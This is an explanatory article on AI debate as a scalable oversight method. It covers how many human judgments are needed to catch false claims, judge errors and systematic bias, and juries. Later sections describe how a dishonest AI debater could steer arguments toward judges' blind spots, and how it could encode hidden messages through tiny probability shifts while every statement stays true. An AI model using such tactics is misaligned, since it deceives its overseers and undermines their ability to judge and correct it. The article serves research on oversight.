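If Alice's main claim is false, at least one of her answers on the next level must be false too. Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. That answer then becomes the claim under debate, and the same reasoning applies to it. To reach a bottom-level claim that a person will recognize as false, Bob has to pick a false answer d times in a row, which happens with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. He may therefore have to repeat the debate a number of times proportional to ρᵈ to be confident of catching a lie.

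Suppose that an argument has three levels and each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, so the bottom level has 970,299 claims. If ρ is 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false main claim, and 191 debates have at least a 95 percent chance. The judge decides one small claim in each debate, and so makes 191 decisions instead of almost a million. If ρ is 50, one debate may have only a 1 in 125,000 chance of catching a false main claim, and Bob may need about 374,000 debates to have a 95 percent chance.

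Extra levels add many debates even when an argument is robust. If ρ is 4 and there are ten levels, ρᵈ is just over a million, and Bob could need more than three million debates. Redundancy reduces the work of checking each level, but a long chain of explanation still takes a lot of work to check.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which they say should make training more stable. They proved these results but did not test the protocol on AI systems or people.

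Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found that a single AI system can sometimes prove to a judge that a result is correct, without an opponent. This works if the computation is fixed in advance and its result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong. Li and colleagues' protocol is more flexible in one way, because Alice can decide how to split a claim during the debate.

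### Why better rules would not remove the cost

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of human judgments needed. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, and the only way to learn how people would judge a claim is to ask them, then no protocol can reliably detect false claims with far fewer than ρᵈ judgments.

Suppose an argument is correct and a checker asks people about m of its bottom-level claims. Li and colleagues show that the argument always has a group of bottom-level claims that would reverse the conclusion if people answered them differently, and that the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any claim in that group. If those answers change, the conclusion becomes false, but the checker usually gets the same answers as before and still accepts it.

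To be right at least 95 percent of the time in both situations, a checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgments. With three levels (d = 3), that is 58 judgments if ρ is 4 and 112,500 if ρ is 50. This holds even if the whole argument is written out and an honest opponent helps the checker.

This lower bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which a person may have to judge only one step. In that protocol, the debaters have already worked out how people would judge all the other steps. The bound applies to the total effort of the debaters and the judge, which includes that work.

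The result shows that no set of debate rules can let a judge check every fragile argument with little work. It doesn't apply when many bottom-level claims are really the same question, because the judge then needs to answer it only once. It also doesn't apply to the steps of a formal proof, which a computer can check without a person's help.

Knowing more about how people make judgments might also help. Theorists have found much stronger protocols for computer programs whose code the debaters can examine. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like code, but suggest that more limited knowledge of it might allow better protocols.

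### What if the judge is wrong?

In these proofs, theorists represent human judgment as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question small enough for a person to judge. They define the correct conclusion as the one that follows from the oracle's answers. This definition treats a person's judgment of a bottom-level claim as always correct, even though real people can make mistakes.

Random mistakes by judges can increase the number of debates needed. Suppose judges err on 1 percent of bottom-level claims. If Alice is right, they will agree with her in all 191 debates only about 15 percent of the time. Bob could instead count how often she fails and reject her claim only if she fails more often than the judges' mistakes would explain. He would then need roughly 850 debates to keep both false acceptance and false rejection near 5 percent. Asking several more people whenever a judge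 disagrees with Alice would probably take less work.

Asking more people doesn't help if most of them would make the same mistake. In a comment on debate, Irving distinguishes the quality of people's judgments from the shortcut that debate provides. In principle, people could judge every branch of an argument and combine the results, and debate is meant to reach the same result while examining far fewer branches. If people are systematically biased, that result may be wrong even when they judge every branch. In the three-level example, they could judge all 970,299 claims and still get the wrong answer, and debate would reach the same answer with fewer judgments.

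In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) discusses protocol changes that may make debate less vulnerable to systematic errors, but he describes the result as a partial remedy. He points out that much depends on other decisions, such as how developers train the judges, when the judges give their opinions, and whether they hear counterarguments first. He adds that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

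Robust arguments also help in some cases. If Alice lists 66 of 99 papers, people would have to misjudge at least 17 of them to give her a false majority. But a single misunderstanding could cause all 17 mistakes, for example if the papers all use the same statistical method and most people don't see its flaw. An argument's sensitivity depends on how many answers would have to be wrong, not on whether those errors would be independent.

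### Blind spots and juries

Training could teach debaters to look for such mistakes. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Suppose people are reliable on 95 percent of simple questions about statistics, but almost everyone gets the other 5 percent wrong. A question chosen at random would expose this weakness one time in 20. But Alice decides how to split her claim, so she may be able to make the conclusion depend on one of those questions every time. Bob's random choice won't help if all the sub-claims he can choose from contain the same trap.

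The detective debates showed that judges have weaknesses that debaters can exploit, but Liu and colleagues told the AI debaters which tactics to use. They did not test whether debaters would discover those tactics through training.

Voudouris suggests using juries of human judges as a partial remedy, but warns that a jury can amplify a bias most jurors share. If 60 percent of people hold the same mistaken belief, the majority of an 11-person jury will be wrong about 75 percent of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98 percent. A developer would therefore need evidence about which mistakes people share before relying on a larger jury.

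An honest opponent might be able to explain the trap before the judge decides. The proofs don't allow for this, because the person at the bottom level only answers a question. In the experiments with jurors, a clear visual explanation helped people recognize flaws in a study. A practical version of these protocols might therefore work better if it allowed some argument at the last step, although a dishonest debater could then argue there too.

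In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limits on human supervision besides bias. People disagree about values, have little time and attention, find it hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and may lack the expertise to check an answer. The theory of debate mainly addresses the shortage of time and attention. Debate can also help with a lack of expertise, but only if the debaters can split a technical claim into pieces that a layperson can judge.

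### True statements that carry a hidden message

A debater may also influence what a judge believes about something other than the question under debate. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, and picks evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict, and every fact may be accurate, but the judge may also form an opinion about who is to blame. The opponent may have no reason to object, because nobody asked about the cause.

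The paper also gives a mathematical example in which a program searches a list for a marked entry and returns the first one it happens to find. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in the first half of the list in one version and in the second half in the other. The program gives a valid answer in either case, but the answer's position is a clue to which version it searched. If the program can choose where to look, it can make the clue stronger without ever giving a wrong answer.

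Long debates leave more room for such messages. The researchers modeled a debater who states a probability at each step and shifts it very slightly up or down to encode the hidden message. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge, but together the shifts can reveal the message, and more steps reveal more of it. The researchers therefore let the opponent challenge the average of many recent estimates, because a small bias that always points the same way is easier to detect in an average than in any one estimate. But this check makes more work for the judge, and it was designed for only one way of sending a message.

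The proofs measure how much extra information the transcript contains. The researchers did not test whether people would notice this information or change their beliefs because of it. Even if people did, the information might do no harm to someone who only had to decide whether to close the bridge, but it could matter much more if that person later had to decide whether the maintenance company was at fault.
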